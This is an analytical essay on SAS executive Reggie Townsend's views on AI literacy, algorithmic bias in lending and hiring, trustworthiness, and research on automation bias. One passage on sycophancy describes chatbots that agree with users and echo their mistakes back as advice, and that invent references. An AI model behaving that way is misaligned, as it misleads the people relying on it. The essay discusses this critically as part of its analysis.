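# Reggie Townsend on AI literacy, bias and equitable outcomes

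## Who Reggie Townsend is and the case he makes

Reggie Townsend is an American technology executive who leads work on AI ethics and governance at SAS, a software company in Cary, North Carolina. In 2022 he joined the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress created to advise the president on AI. Since 2023 he has made much the same case to senators, business audiences, universities and journalists. He says everyone needs a basic understanding of AI because it already affects everyone. He also argues that biased systems do the most harm to people who are already disadvantaged, and that those people will trust AI only if they help to shape it.

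### SAS and the Data Ethics Practice

Jim Goodnight and John Sall founded SAS in 1976, according to WRAL TechWire's *Digital nervous system from SAS is getting smarter with AI, exec says* (2023), and the company became known for its data analysis software. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described SAS as the largest privately owned software company in America during the panel discussion in Brookings' *The Future of AI* (2023). SAS and its customers increasingly use AI to process data and make decisions, according to Axios' *SAS' data ethics chief talks about keeping an ethical eye on AI* (2023). The company does not train the large generative models behind chatbots. Townsend said in CIO&Leader's *The greatest risk with Gen AI isn’t the tech, its misplaced trust* that SAS is more likely to appear in applications that use those models' output.

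Townsend came to ethics from the commercial side of the industry. He worked at Motorola, IBM and Sun Microsystems and joined SAS around 2015, according to the 2026 show notes of The Bridgecast, a business technology podcast. He studied engineering and business, and he cheerfully told the Brookings audience that he is not a computer scientist and doesn't want to become one.

On 10 May 2022 SAS (2022) announced a company-wide programme of "responsible innovation" guided by its Data Ethics Practice, which Townsend led. The practice, a team from several parts of the company, advises product developers and helps staff and customers use data systems in ways that serve people's well-being, agency and equity. It follows six principles: human-centricity, inclusivity, transparency, accountability, robustness, and privacy and security. Staff training starts with these principles and then moves to awkward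 cases. In Datanami's *Reggie Townsend Unpacks the SAS Approach to Responsible AI*, Townsend gave the example of how much a salesperson should disclose about a system's capabilities while trying to sell it.

He was the practice's director at first and a vice president by April 2023. His present title, Vice President of AI Ethics, Governance and Social Impact, dates from about March 2026. An earlier version of his SAS biography still had the old title on 12 March, and a trade magazine was using the new one by 20 March. The current version on the company blog, SAS's *Reggie Townsend*, lists a wider set of teams under the new title: the original ethics practice, advice to customers on AI governance, work on standards and regulation, accessibility, and programmes on AI and society. In a September 2026 press release, however, SAS called him "Vice President, Data Ethics".

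### EqualAI and the advisory committee

Outside SAS, Townsend sits on the board of EqualAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce unconscious bias in how people develop and use AI. EqualAI (2022) announced his appointment and SAS's corporate membership in the same notice on 31 May 2022. The organisation develops standards and tools, seeks regulatory and legislative solutions, and trains senior executives in responsible AI governance. Its president, Miriam Vogel, also chaired NAIAC when Townsend joined.

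The Department of Commerce appointed the committee's first 27 members on 14 April 2022. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists Townsend with people from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the labour federation AFL-CIO and several universities. Congress had provided for the committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* sets out the committee's remit, which includes American competitiveness, the state of the science, the workforce, legal rights, and whether the government's AI programme deals adequately with societal issues.

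NAIAC could only advise. At Brookings, Vogel said that the members read their mandate strictly and saw their audience as the president and the White House. When someone asked about repealing a law that shields internet platforms from liability, she replied that this was a matter for legislators. She also said that each member served, and was speaking that day, in an individual capacity. Townsend, who had belonged to the committee's working group on the workforce, repeated this disclaimer more than once. His views are his own, even where they resemble the committee's recommendations. He is no longer on NAIAC, and in July 2026 the committee had no meetings scheduled.

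### "Jim Crow 3.0"

At the Brookings event in April 2023, Townsend described how he came to the subject. He had taken a casual interest in AI and taught himself a little. Then colleagues at SAS introduced him to the problem of bias, he watched some documentaries, and he had what he called an "oh crap moment". As an African-American man, he said, he saw "an opportunity for Jim Crow 3.0", and he decided to work on a solution rather than watch from the sidelines. The Data Ethics Practice followed many months later.

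"Jim Crow" refers to the laws and customs that segregated Black people from white people, mainly in the South, from the late nineteenth century until the civil rights laws of the 1960s. They covered schools, transport and public places, and they kept most Black Southerners from voting. Some of the rules never mentioned race. Lawmakers could require every would-be voter to pay a tax or pass a reading test, knowing that this would exclude many Black people. The "3.0" plays on software version numbers, and Townsend did not say what he counted as version 2.0.

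The older voting rules are the closest match to what worries him. A model that scores loan applicants may have no field for race and still reject Black applicants far more often, because it relies on something correlated with race, such as postcode. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule or model that does not mention a group produces a markedly worse result for that group. The analogy is weaker on motive, because legislators wrote the Jim Crow laws to exclude, whereas Townsend thinks most people who build AI act in good faith. He fears a similar result that nobody planned, which is harder to see and to blame on anyone.

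In the same answer, he said that AI also offers great rewards and that people may become less alarmed as they learn more about it. He often takes this middle position. In a university talk reported in Kenan Institute's *Dean's Speaker Series*, he rejected both the picture of a society where computers do all the work and that of one where people end up subservient to droids.

### The statement to the Senate

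Townsend's most complete short statement of his views is the paper he submitted to a US Senate "AI Insight Forum" on 1 November 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI, so he set up nine private meetings between senators and invited experts. This one, the fourth, covered "high-impact" uses of AI in fields such as finance, health care and justice. Miller (2023) recorded in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* that sixteen guests attended the two-hour meeting. They included critics of algorithmic decision-making, representatives of civil rights groups, Capital One and Google, and the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Some guests found the meeting too short.

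Townsend (2023), in *Written Statement of Reggie Townsend*, divided his case into three parts.

The first is AI literacy. Townsend thinks all Americans, employed or not, should understand how they produce data, how organisations collect it and feed it into models, and how people can use AI to deceive. He believes AI should be "done for us" and not "done to us", and he thinks only an educated public can tell the difference.

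The second is what he calls inclusive contribution. AI enters a society that already treats people unequally and may spread that inequality at scale, regardless of what its makers intend. People the technology industry has historically left out should therefore help design, develop and deploy AI, and the industry should value them as contributors as much as it values them as customers.

The third is demonstrable trustworthiness. Providers should be able to show that a system works as intended, from the first idea until they retire it. He wants simple but robust standards for detecting bias, explaining and auditing decisions, and monitoring models, and he wants labels that ordinary people can read.

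Townsend presents the three parts without explaining most of the links between them. The argument seems to run as follows. AI affects people who never chose it, on a very large scale. It learns from and operates in an unequal society, so its mistakes will tend to fall on those who are already worse off. Even with good intentions, a narrow group of developers will overlook harms it has never experienced, which is why he calls for wider participation. Outsiders need some understanding of the technology to take part usefully or judge what a company offers them, so he also calls for literacy. But even a well-informed public can do little with a system nobody can inspect, so he wants audits and labels. If all three are in place, people have grounds for trust.

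The three demands depend on one another. A label is useless to someone who cannot interpret it, and people who understand AI in general still need facts about the particular system that turned down their loan. Participation affects both, because those who take part decide which failures the developers look for.

Townsend's most important claim is that broader participation reduces harm. He asserts it confidently, and it is plausible, but he cites no study for it in the statement. He also wants AI literacy to ease fear and to help people choose in their own interest, and these aims can conflict. Someone who learns how a hiring model works may become more worried, with good reason. He reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and he treats the figure as a sign of distrust to overcome, though it might equally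 be a sign that people were paying attention.

Townsend also argued that predictions of doom distract from harms that already exist in health care, public safety and banking, and that there was no evidence to support worry about the end of humanity. But he added that it would be shortsighted to dismiss so many experts, and that extreme threats deserve some resources, in proportion to their probability. The forum gave him a prominent platform but did little to test his premises, because his audience already largely agreed with them. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, had already contrasted talk of doomsday with the "real pain" that existing systems cause, and had named biased lending, medical data and facial recognition as examples.

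### Bias, equity and trust

In Townsend's argument, bias means a systematic tilt in data, models or human judgement that can lead to unfair treatment of some groups. He does not think anyone can remove it altogether. "Bias exists because humans exist," he said in Techzine's *AI without ethics will never truly serve humanity*. He also does not think all bias is bad. In CIO&Leader's *AI Governance Is Not a Policy Exercise. It Is a Leadership Test*, he gave the example of medical treatment that takes account of women's different biological needs. He thinks technologists should find biases, flag those that could do harm in the model's intended use, and work out how to reduce them. This is sensible, but someone must decide which biases are harmful, and the people affected may judge differently from the vendor.

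AI literacy means a basic understanding of what AI does, its benefits and risks, and how it affects daily life. It does not require being able to build AI. Townsend compares it to what everyone knows about electricity.

"Equitable outcomes" is harder to define. It means a fair distribution of AI's benefits and harms across groups, and Townsend's insistence that "impact disregards intention" shows that he cares about results, not only procedures. But he doesn't specify a single measure of fairness. A bank that wants to treat two groups of applicants fairly could approve the same share of each group, or it could give people who would repay the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. If the groups repay at different rates, a model that meets one standard can easily fail the other. Agreeing with Townsend that outcomes should be equitable therefore doesn't settle which standard the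 bank should use.

The last distinction is between trusted AI, which people rely on, and trustworthy AI, which deserves that reliance because others can check its fairness, reliability and accountability. AI is often one without the other. Townsend has agreed that people trust generative AI more when its interface is more human-like, but a friendly manner is no evidence of accuracy. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgement even when the system is wrong, is also undeserved trust. Conversely, people sometimes refuse a reliable tool because they dislike the company behind it.

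Townsend prefers "trustworthy" to "responsible" because, he says, nobody would sign up for irresponsible AI. Yet the Bridgecast notes explain "trustworthy" in terms of whether people will invest their trust in the technology, which is different from whether it deserves their trust. A company that sells AI has a reason to want that trust either way. The word "demonstrable" in the Senate statement matters because it requires the seller to produce something that a sceptic can examine.

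### The record of his views

Townsend has set out these ideas in the Senate statement, the Brookings panel, posts on SAS's blog, talks, and interviews with the trade press, some of them sponsored by SAS. Most are short. They show what he believes and how he phrases it, but contain few studies or worked cases.

SAS also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its Viya platform has features for assessing bias, explaining models and tracking how they drift over time. At the company's conference in May 2023, Datanami reported, Townsend said he believed SAS had the most comprehensive trustworthy AI platform on the planet for data scientists and developers. Six months later he urged the Senate to aim for standards that cover much the same things as Viya's features. He may well be right about the standards, but SAS would gain from rules that require tools it already sells, so the case for those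 rules needs support from people without a commercial interest in them.

Few interviewers press him on any of this. At Brookings the hardest questions came from the audience. One person asked whether the provider or the user should answer for disinformation that an AI system produces. Townsend conceded that NAIAC's draft report did not include an answer, and suggested seeing how far existing law applies before writing many new laws. The trade press has left larger points unchallenged. "Governance does slow us down," he told SiliconANGLE (2023), adding that an occasional pause is a good idea. In his 2026 interview with CIO&Leader he said that governance does not slow innovation and in fact speeds it up. The two statements can be reconciled, since a pause at the start may save time later, but the interviewer moved on to the next question.

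## What he means by AI literacy, and whether it protects people

### AI common sense

Townsend's fullest account of AI literacy is an article SAS (2023) published on its blog on 25 May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release. He calls the minimum everyone should have "AI common sense", and describes it as an understanding of how AI affects one's own well-being. This does not require knowing terms such as "neural network" or "large language model".

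For Townsend, AI literacy starts with knowing that AI systems carry human bias. A hiring program, for example, may favour some kinds of applicant because it learned from past employers' choices. He wants ordinary users to remember that a system's judgement may be flawed, even while developers work on the problem.

He also wants people to resist automation bias, which he traces to our experience with machines such as calculators. We are right to trust a calculator because it follows fixed rules, but AI predicts an answer from past data, so it can repeat old biases, make false connections or invent something that sounds reasonable. His example is a doctor who relies on an AI system's diagnosis despite contradictory evidence.

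The remaining element is checking, which Townsend sums up as "trust but verify". He would check a system until it has repeatedly proved accurate, especially where the stakes are high. He advises readers of AI-generated news to look for the same claim in several sources, and anyone who sees an inflammatory picture to look for consistent images from other angles and trustworthy first-hand reporting. Some of this advice will become less useful, because an image generator that can render one scene from several viewpoints can fake the images from other angles.

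AI common sense is clearly distinct from coding skill, and at Brookings Townsend wanted artists, teachers, mechanics and baristas to have it without learning to code. The boundary between AI literacy and digital literacy is less clear, and he moves between the two terms in TahawulTech's *Balancing innovation while preserving humanity is key in AI era*, an interview from a 2025 conference in Dubai. But a person can be digitally literate without being AI literate. Someone who banks online and recognises a fraudulent email may not know that the bank's chatbot can make up an answer. In the same interview, Townsend separates literacy from fluency, saying that not everyone will be fluent but everyone must understand the basics. A person can also be fluent without being literate, like a student who gets excellent essays out of a chatbot but doesn't know that it invents references.

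Townsend now expects more of an AI-literate person. In his interview with CIO&Leader about misplaced trust, he said the most critical skill is the ability to "interrogate outputs" and use them responsibly in decisions. In Dubai he gave literacy a political purpose. He said the top AI companies are worth more than most nations, and that citizens need "the language and literacy to question and engage" if they are to hold that power to account.

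Questioning an answer on a screen is quite different from holding a company to account for a system one may never have seen. A citizen who wants to do the latter needs allies and a right to an answer, as well as the vocabulary to ask.

### "For us, not to us"

Townsend's argument for universal literacy has roughly these steps:

1. AI already judges, watches and influences everyone, including people who never chose to use it.
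2. People who understand the basics can weigh its risks and rewards for themselves.
3. People who can do that can tell whether AI serves their interests, and can press for it to do so.
4. So widespread literacy helps to make AI something done "for us" and not "to us".

The first step is sound. The second is plausible, but it depends largely on what counts as the basics. Susan Gonzales, who runs an AI education nonprofit and sat on the Brookings panel with Townsend, gave the example of a lender's AI tool that counts the mistakes an applicant makes on the form. People make more mistakes on a phone, so applying on one may lose them the loan. An applicant who knows this can use a computer instead, but a basic course on AI might not mention it.

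The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Townsend states in a weaker and a stronger form. In the Senate statement, he said only that it takes an educated public to know the difference between "for us" and "to us". In *How can we ensure that everyone benefits from the AI explosion?*, an article about India, he wrote that literacy gives people the confidence to engage policymakers, employers and neighbours, and that once we can weigh risk and reward "we can ensure" that AI is done for us. The weaker claim is reasonable, but the stronger one requires people to have some power over the decision, which confidence does not give them. Townsend told Datanami that he wanted everyone to be able to make "a willful choice" about how AI will or won't affect them. Hardly anyone can choose whether an insurer scores them, though anyone can choose not to use a chatbot.

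The first step is also why he won't leave literacy to employers. When Townsend wrote to the Senate, President Biden had recently issued an executive order promoting AI literacy among federal staff. Townsend wanted the government to extend the effort to all workers and to people outside the workforce, partly through a national campaign. Pensioners and students also produce data and receive deepfakes. A workplace course will probably teach staff to use the tools their employer has bought, which is not much help when a scammer phones them using a faked voice to ask for money.

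### What he tells workers

Townsend acknowledged at Brookings that "there will be displacement" of jobs, and pointed to self-service tills and cash machines. He expected AI to affect both service workers and knowledge workers, and said that people in vulnerable positions need to know which skills would help them move up or sideways. He advised people to "start from where you are" by learning the fundamentals from free material online, then working out how AI might help or threaten what they already do. He also thought AI would often assist people without replacing them. Programmers, for example, could hand routine testing to an AI assistant and spend more time on the creative part of the job.

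In a November 2025 post on the SAS blog, Townsend wrote that economic pressures, market corrections and changes of strategy had caused most of the recent layoffs, rather than wholesale replacement by AI. He gave no figures. He concluded that our choices shape the future of work, which is true but incomplete, because a shop assistant and a chief executive do not have the same choices.

By 2026 he was talking about the executives. On The Bridgecast he described what the show notes call the "hollow pipeline" problem, in which senior employees who use AI heavily can produce so much that hiring juniors seems unnecessary. When the senior employees leave, they take their knowledge with them, and the firm has trained nobody to replace them. He made a similar point about the economy, saying "we will have missed the boat by a long shot" if AI agents raise GDP while the people who used to do the work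 fall behind.

This is a good argument, and it limits his earlier advice. A graduate can learn the fundamentals and all the recommended skills, but she has nowhere to practise them if firms stop hiring juniors. AI literacy may help her see the problem coming, but only employers can keep the junior posts open.

### The electricity comparison

Townsend has explained AI literacy by comparing it to basic knowledge of electricity since at least 2023. Few people know how an electrical transformer works, but everyone knows not to put a fork in a socket, and most people learned that before any science lesson. He told Datanami that he wants the same "base level of 'don't stick a fork in the wall' knowledge about AI". This is a modest standard, and the comparison may reassure people who think the subject is too technical for them.

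A data science student in the Brookings audience, who had also studied electricity, said the fork rule "seems like a self-enforcing rule" and asked how anyone would enforce limits on AI. His question points to a weakness in the comparison. Someone who puts a fork in a socket gets a shock at once, knows what caused it and doesn't do it again. But an applicant whom a hiring model unfairly rejects just gets a polite email. She can't see how the model treated other applicants, and she may never learn that there was a model. She is also harmed by the employer's decision to use the model rather than by any mistake of her own.

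Household electricity is fairly safe even for people who know nothing about it, because wiring codes, insulation and circuit breakers protect them. So the comparison supports built-in safeguards and competent inspection at least as strongly as it supports public education. Townsend has partly drawn this conclusion himself. On the same panel, he used sockets and plug converters to argue for common international standards, although plug standards mainly make devices compatible rather than safe.

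Townsend's answer to the student was "both and". Enforcement would play a part "at some point", but rules had to come first, and in the meantime people needed to understand enough to avoid harming themselves by accident. In March 2023 he had told Axios that regulators would never outrun innovation, and that the country should let innovation happen, keep watch, and harness it as it approaches a critical mass. On that timetable, people would start using new systems with little except their own common sense to protect them.

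### Who has to do the checking

An obvious objection is that AI literacy shifts responsibility from the companies that make AI to the people who use it. Once schools have taught everyone to check AI's answers, a company can blame the person who didn't. Some of Townsend's remarks can be read this way. He told Datanami that "We all share this responsibility," and that the question could not be what governments or technology companies were going to do, but "What are *we* going to do?"

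Townsend plainly means literacy to add to the provider's duties, which makes his position as a whole less convenient for companies than a call for literacy alone. In SiliconANGLE's *How SAS champions responsible AI with ethical, transparent innovation* (2025), he described his job as making sure that "wherever our software shows up", it does not hurt people. Providers would also be responsible for the audits he proposed to the Senate, and on the SAS blog he called regulation "necessary, but not sufficient".

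But if several parties share a responsibility, somebody has to say how much belongs to each, and Townsend doesn't do that in his answers. If a chatbot gives false medical information and a reader who has taken an AI literacy course acts on it, it seems wrong to put much of the blame on her. The company can test its system thousands of times, while she sees one answer and probably asked because she didn't know.

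### Less fear and more scepticism

Townsend promises that literacy will ease people's fear of AI and also make them more sceptical of it. These effects are compatible because fear of a technology is different from distrust of its answers. A person can fear what AI will do to society and still copy whatever a chatbot tells her, and literacy could in principle reduce both.

Some evidence fits this. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) compared people's scores on objective tests of AI knowledge with their inclination to use AI. Across seven studies, they generally found that people who knew less about AI were more inclined to use it. In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how far they would let a chatbot do their writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (hand in its text unchanged).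 Ten more correct answers went with a rating about half a point lower. The researchers' explanation is that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works, and that awe makes them want to use it. Most people expect the opposite pattern. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurer which customers they would target with AI products, all of them chose those with higher AI literacy.

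A survey of 1,000 people by Tully and colleagues comes closest to supporting Townsend's promise. People with higher literacy scores were less afraid of AI's impact on humanity and thought AI more capable, yet they were slightly less eager to adopt it. In another study, more knowledgeable people were less keen on AI for work that seems to need distinctly human qualities, and keener on it for other work. This looks like the weighing of risk and reward that Townsend hopes for. However, the researchers measured literacy and did not teach it, so something else about the more knowledgeable people may explain the pattern. A student may also prefer to write her own essay and still be unable to spot a chatbot's errors.

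One of the seven studies, which asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool, also seems to support a narrower conclusion than it first appeared to. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) analysed the tools separately and found a strong link between lower AI literacy and use of image generators, health apps and other tools that don't mainly produce text. For each standard deviation of extra literacy, the odds of having tried such a tool were about a third lower. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was weak, and whether it was statistically significant depended on which other factors he controlled for. People with less AI literacy may therefore try more kinds of AI tool without relying more on chatbots. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) similarly found that students' AI literacy predicted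 how they relied on language models, but not how much.

Some people who learn more about AI will decide to use it less, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that literacy will increase its use. Townsend wrote in his article on India that taking advantage of the technology "begins with AI literacy", and it may. But by his own standard of informed choice, a decision to use AI less should also count as a success.

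### Whether training stops automation bias

It is harder to show that people who have learned about AI catch its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that closely matches Townsend's example of the doctor. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. This group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with sound suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's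 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial included no untrained physicians to compare them with, so the training may have helped, but it did not fully protect them. This counts against the idea that literacy protects people, because these were experts working in their own field who had received far more instruction than any public campaign could offer.

Shorter lessons can even backfire. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian school-leavers to read either a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, or a brief general introduction. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Those who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference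 that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19%, which was a statistically significant difference. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it shows the problem with scepticism as a goal, because the students needed to tell good answers from bad ones and a general warning seems to have made them warier of the good ones.

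Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop at a French middle school, where pupils aged 13 to 15 practised writing prompts, judging the answers and trying again. Two days later they worked on six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out important information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, against 66.7% among pupils who had not attended. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, against 27.9%. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly higher marks. This supports Townsend's later emphasis on interrogating outputs, but the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than individuals at random, the final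 sample was only 116 pupils, and nobody knows whether the habit lasted longer than two days.

In the same study, pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and about their own thinking did not reliably predict what they did. Feeling informed may even be a hazard. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes experiments in which some 500 people used ChatGPT on reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Those who considered themselves more AI literate overestimated their performance more. Anyone who judges a literacy programme by asking participants how much they learned could therefore mistake overconfidence for progress.

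Another problem with "trust but verify" is that Townsend would let people relax once a system has repeatedly proved accurate, and a run of accurate answers is what makes them less careful. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when it was correct. Inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, compared with 79.7%. Townsend would presumably want a longer record than ten cases, but a longer record would probably make people trust the system even more. Today's models make fewer mistakes than the ones in these experiments,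 so users will see longer runs of correct answers and have less reason to keep checking.

Some errors also start with the user. Chatbots tend to agree with people, so a person who includes a mistake in her question may get it back as advice. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) taught participants about AI and how to write better prompts. The chatbot then copied participants' mistakes less directly and gave better advice. But their errors still got into its answers, and when that happened they did worse on the task. The researchers concluded that literacy and prompting skill may not be enough, and that the systems need to change.

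## How he says biased AI harms people already disadvantaged

### How old inequality gets into new decisions

Townsend's clearest example of how biased AI does harm is mortgage lending. From the 1930s, American lenders and federal agencies marked many Black neighbourhoods as bad risks and withheld mortgages there, a practice known as redlining. Weldon (2022), in *U.S. Seeks Expert Insights on Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Townsend's worry about lenders who tie creditworthiness to a ZIP code with that history. People who would repay a loan may be turned down because of where they were born or what schooling they could get.

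Automation then spreads the error. A biased model repeats it for every applicant to the bank, while a prejudiced loan officer harms only the people he deals with. Townsend called this a "highly scalable, hyper-focused risk". He also worried that automation takes the loan officer out of the process. Loan officers helped carry out redlining, so this is less clearly a loss, but it does remove someone who might notice that a sound applicant has been refused. His point has become more pressing. SAS's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that banks are moving towards AI that makes key credit decisions on its own, even if the banks can't explain those decisions.

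A formula can repeat past discrimination even if it doesn't use ZIP codes. SAS (2023) gives the example of credit cards. American banks began issuing plastic cards in 1958, but women and minorities could not get them on their own until the mid-1970s. By then lenders wanted to see a credit history, which these applicants had never been allowed to build.

These harms can occur without anyone intending them. At Brookings, Miriam Vogel warned that AI could scale up discrimination without the perpetrator knowing. Townsend's phrase for this is "impact disregards intention". In a Dublin talk reported in University College Dublin's *How to ensure AI reflects us more fairly* (2025), he said people should therefore own the consequences of their actions, intended or not. That seems right, because the bank's good intentions don't help the family that loses the house.

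Accurate data can also do harm. The notes to SAS's podcast episode with Townsend, *Creating a Healthier World with Ethical AI*, say that Black neighbourhoods like the one in Chicago where he grew up are more likely to lack shops selling healthy food, and that residents have poorer health as a result. A model might correctly predict more illness there. A health department could use that prediction to decide where to open a clinic, but an insurer could use it to charge residents more. Someone who knows the history is more likely to see that the higher charges would add to the residents' disadvantage.

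### Languages missing from the data

Townsend makes a related argument about the Global South, the poorer countries mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. He told CIO&Leader that AI development and computing power are concentrated in the Global North, and that AI systems contain "northern biases" and lack many southern languages. In Dublin he said large technology companies and wealthy nations had benefited most from AI so far.

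The harm here comes from gaps in the data. A health chatbot trained on little text in a patient's language may misunderstand her symptoms even if nothing in its training data insults or undervalues people like her. More text in her language would help, but more records of redlining would not help the mortgage applicant, because they would only reinforce the pattern the model had already learned.

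Townsend also thinks countries that adopt AI later have an advantage, because they could shape it around equity, resilience and their own workforce, and avoid depending on northern suppliers. The idea is attractive, but he also said in the same interview that the harms of generative AI are most likely to originate in the large foundation models that other products are built on. A country that adopts those models late still gets their biases unless it can afford to train its own or adapt them heavily, and he doesn't say who would pay for this.

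### "For whom might it fail?"

Townsend told CIO&Leader that before using an AI system, leaders should ask what it is for, how far they are willing to take it, and "for whom might it fail?" If they find harm, they should rethink the system or reduce the damage.

Townsend told SiliconANGLE that in banking, SAS asks who is potentially most vulnerable when a lender decides on loans or declines someone's credit because of a fraud check. The question is useful because an average doesn't show who is most vulnerable. A fraud model that wrongly blocks one payment in a thousand may look excellent, but a customer with one card and no savings may go home without groceries when a payment is blocked, while a customer with several cards will use another. In medicine, a hospital asking the same question would check a diagnostic tool on the patients it sees least often, as well as on patients overall.

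He told Weldon that SAS assumes that if it looks after the most vulnerable people, everyone else "will be okay". This is sometimes true, as a speech recogniser that copes with strong accents will probably cope with mild ones. But it isn't true when people compete for something scarce. An employer with 50 jobs who hires more people from one group must hire fewer from another. That may well be just, but some of the people who miss out on a job as a result will not be okay.

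Asking the question also doesn't settle who must act on the answer. Townsend said that SAS advises its customers but that they often make the final decision. Venkatasubramanian (2023), in *Testimony of Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, told the US employment discrimination agency that this division of labour was a problem in hiring because vendors and employers shifted responsibility to each other. But Townsend also said that SAS considers whether to sell to certain customers for certain purposes, which is when a vendor has most power to prevent harm.

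### Whether bias can be solved

In March 2023 Townsend told Axios, "We'll never strip bias from data because the data comes from humans." Two months later he wrote on the SAS blog that learned bias "isn't unsolvable". The two statements are compatible because the first is about the data and the second is about what a model does with them.

In the blog post, Townsend wanted developers to train models on more varied data, test them for disparate impact on different groups, monitor them for drift as conditions change, and combine people and technology in a system of checks that can override unintended bias. Most of this would be unnecessary if anyone could clean the data completely. A bank can't undo redlining, but it can check whether its model rejects too many good applicants from certain streets and, if so, change the model. A year earlier, Townsend had told Weldon he thought the risk of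 discrimination would never disappear, but that companies could measure it and reduce some of it.

Townsend's phrase "isn't unsolvable" was still a poor choice, since it suggests that the problem will one day be over. He has since been more careful, telling CIO&Leader that technologists would not eliminate bias "nor should we attempt to", and that a lender or a hospital needs to check its models far more often than a construction company does. According to Techzine, he also warned that synthetic data, which developers generate to fill gaps in real data, can create biases of its own.

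The marketing from Townsend's employer, SAS, is less careful than he is. *Build without bias* (2025) says the company is "committed to removing bias from the equation" and that customers can trust their AI to make ethical decisions. But the feature it advertises only changes how much weight each record carries during training, to narrow a gap between groups. Townsend recommends this kind of bias management, but he also recommends monitoring, which a customer who took the slogan literally might stop doing.

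### A hiring example

Someone has to decide which gap matters before trying to narrow it. Suppose an employer uses a model to screen two groups of 1,000 applicants. In both groups, the model passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 700 | 500 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 560 | 400 |
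| Unqualified applicants who pass | 30 | 50 |
| All who pass | 590 | 450 |

Qualified applicants have the same chance in either group, and so do unqualified applicants. Statisticians call this equalised odds. The model therefore also meets a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which requires only the qualified applicants' chances to match.

The model does badly on disparate impact. *Explore Fairness Metrics for Credit Scoring Model*, from the software company MathWorks, defines the usual measure as the share of the minority group that gets the good result divided by the same share of the majority group. With B as the minority, that is 45% divided by 59%, or 0.76. MathWorks treats only a ratio of 1 as fair. The model also fails the four-fifths rule, a looser screening rule long used in US employment practice, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring method may be discriminating.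 An employer can still argue that the method is necessary for the job, so failing does not prove that it broke the law. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, though rejected applicants can still sue.

No adjustment to the model can meet every standard at once. If q is the qualified share of a group, the share that passes is 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.7q. When the model passes qualified people at the same rate in both groups, and does the same for unqualified people, the group with the larger qualified share will have a higher pass rate. The exception is a model that passes qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would be useless. To equalize the groups' pass rates, the employer could pass 590 people from group B, but at least 90 of them would be unqualified because the group has only 500 qualified applicants.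 It could instead pass only 450 people from group A, but it would then turn away at least 250 who are qualified.

Equal error rates may look fairer in this example because it assumes that the employer knows who is qualified. Suppose the employer relied on past managers' ratings, and those managers underrated 200 capable people in group B. Each group then actually has 700 qualified applicants. In group B, the model passes 400 of the 500 whom the managers recognised, but only 20 of the other 200 if it treats them like the rest of the applicants rated unqualified. A qualified applicant then has an 80% chance of passing in group A and a 60% chance in group B. The employer's records would still show equal error rates because they contain the managers' mistake, so the only warning would have been the ratio of 0.76.

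### Which measure Townsend and SAS choose

Townsend does not choose a measure. He wants bias reviews to depend on how a model is used, which is a reasonable ground for not using the same measure for a loan and a cancer test. But he doesn't say which measure suits the loan. One of SAS's published principles is that AI should improve equity and not make inequities worse, but it also doesn't include a way to tell whether AI is doing so.

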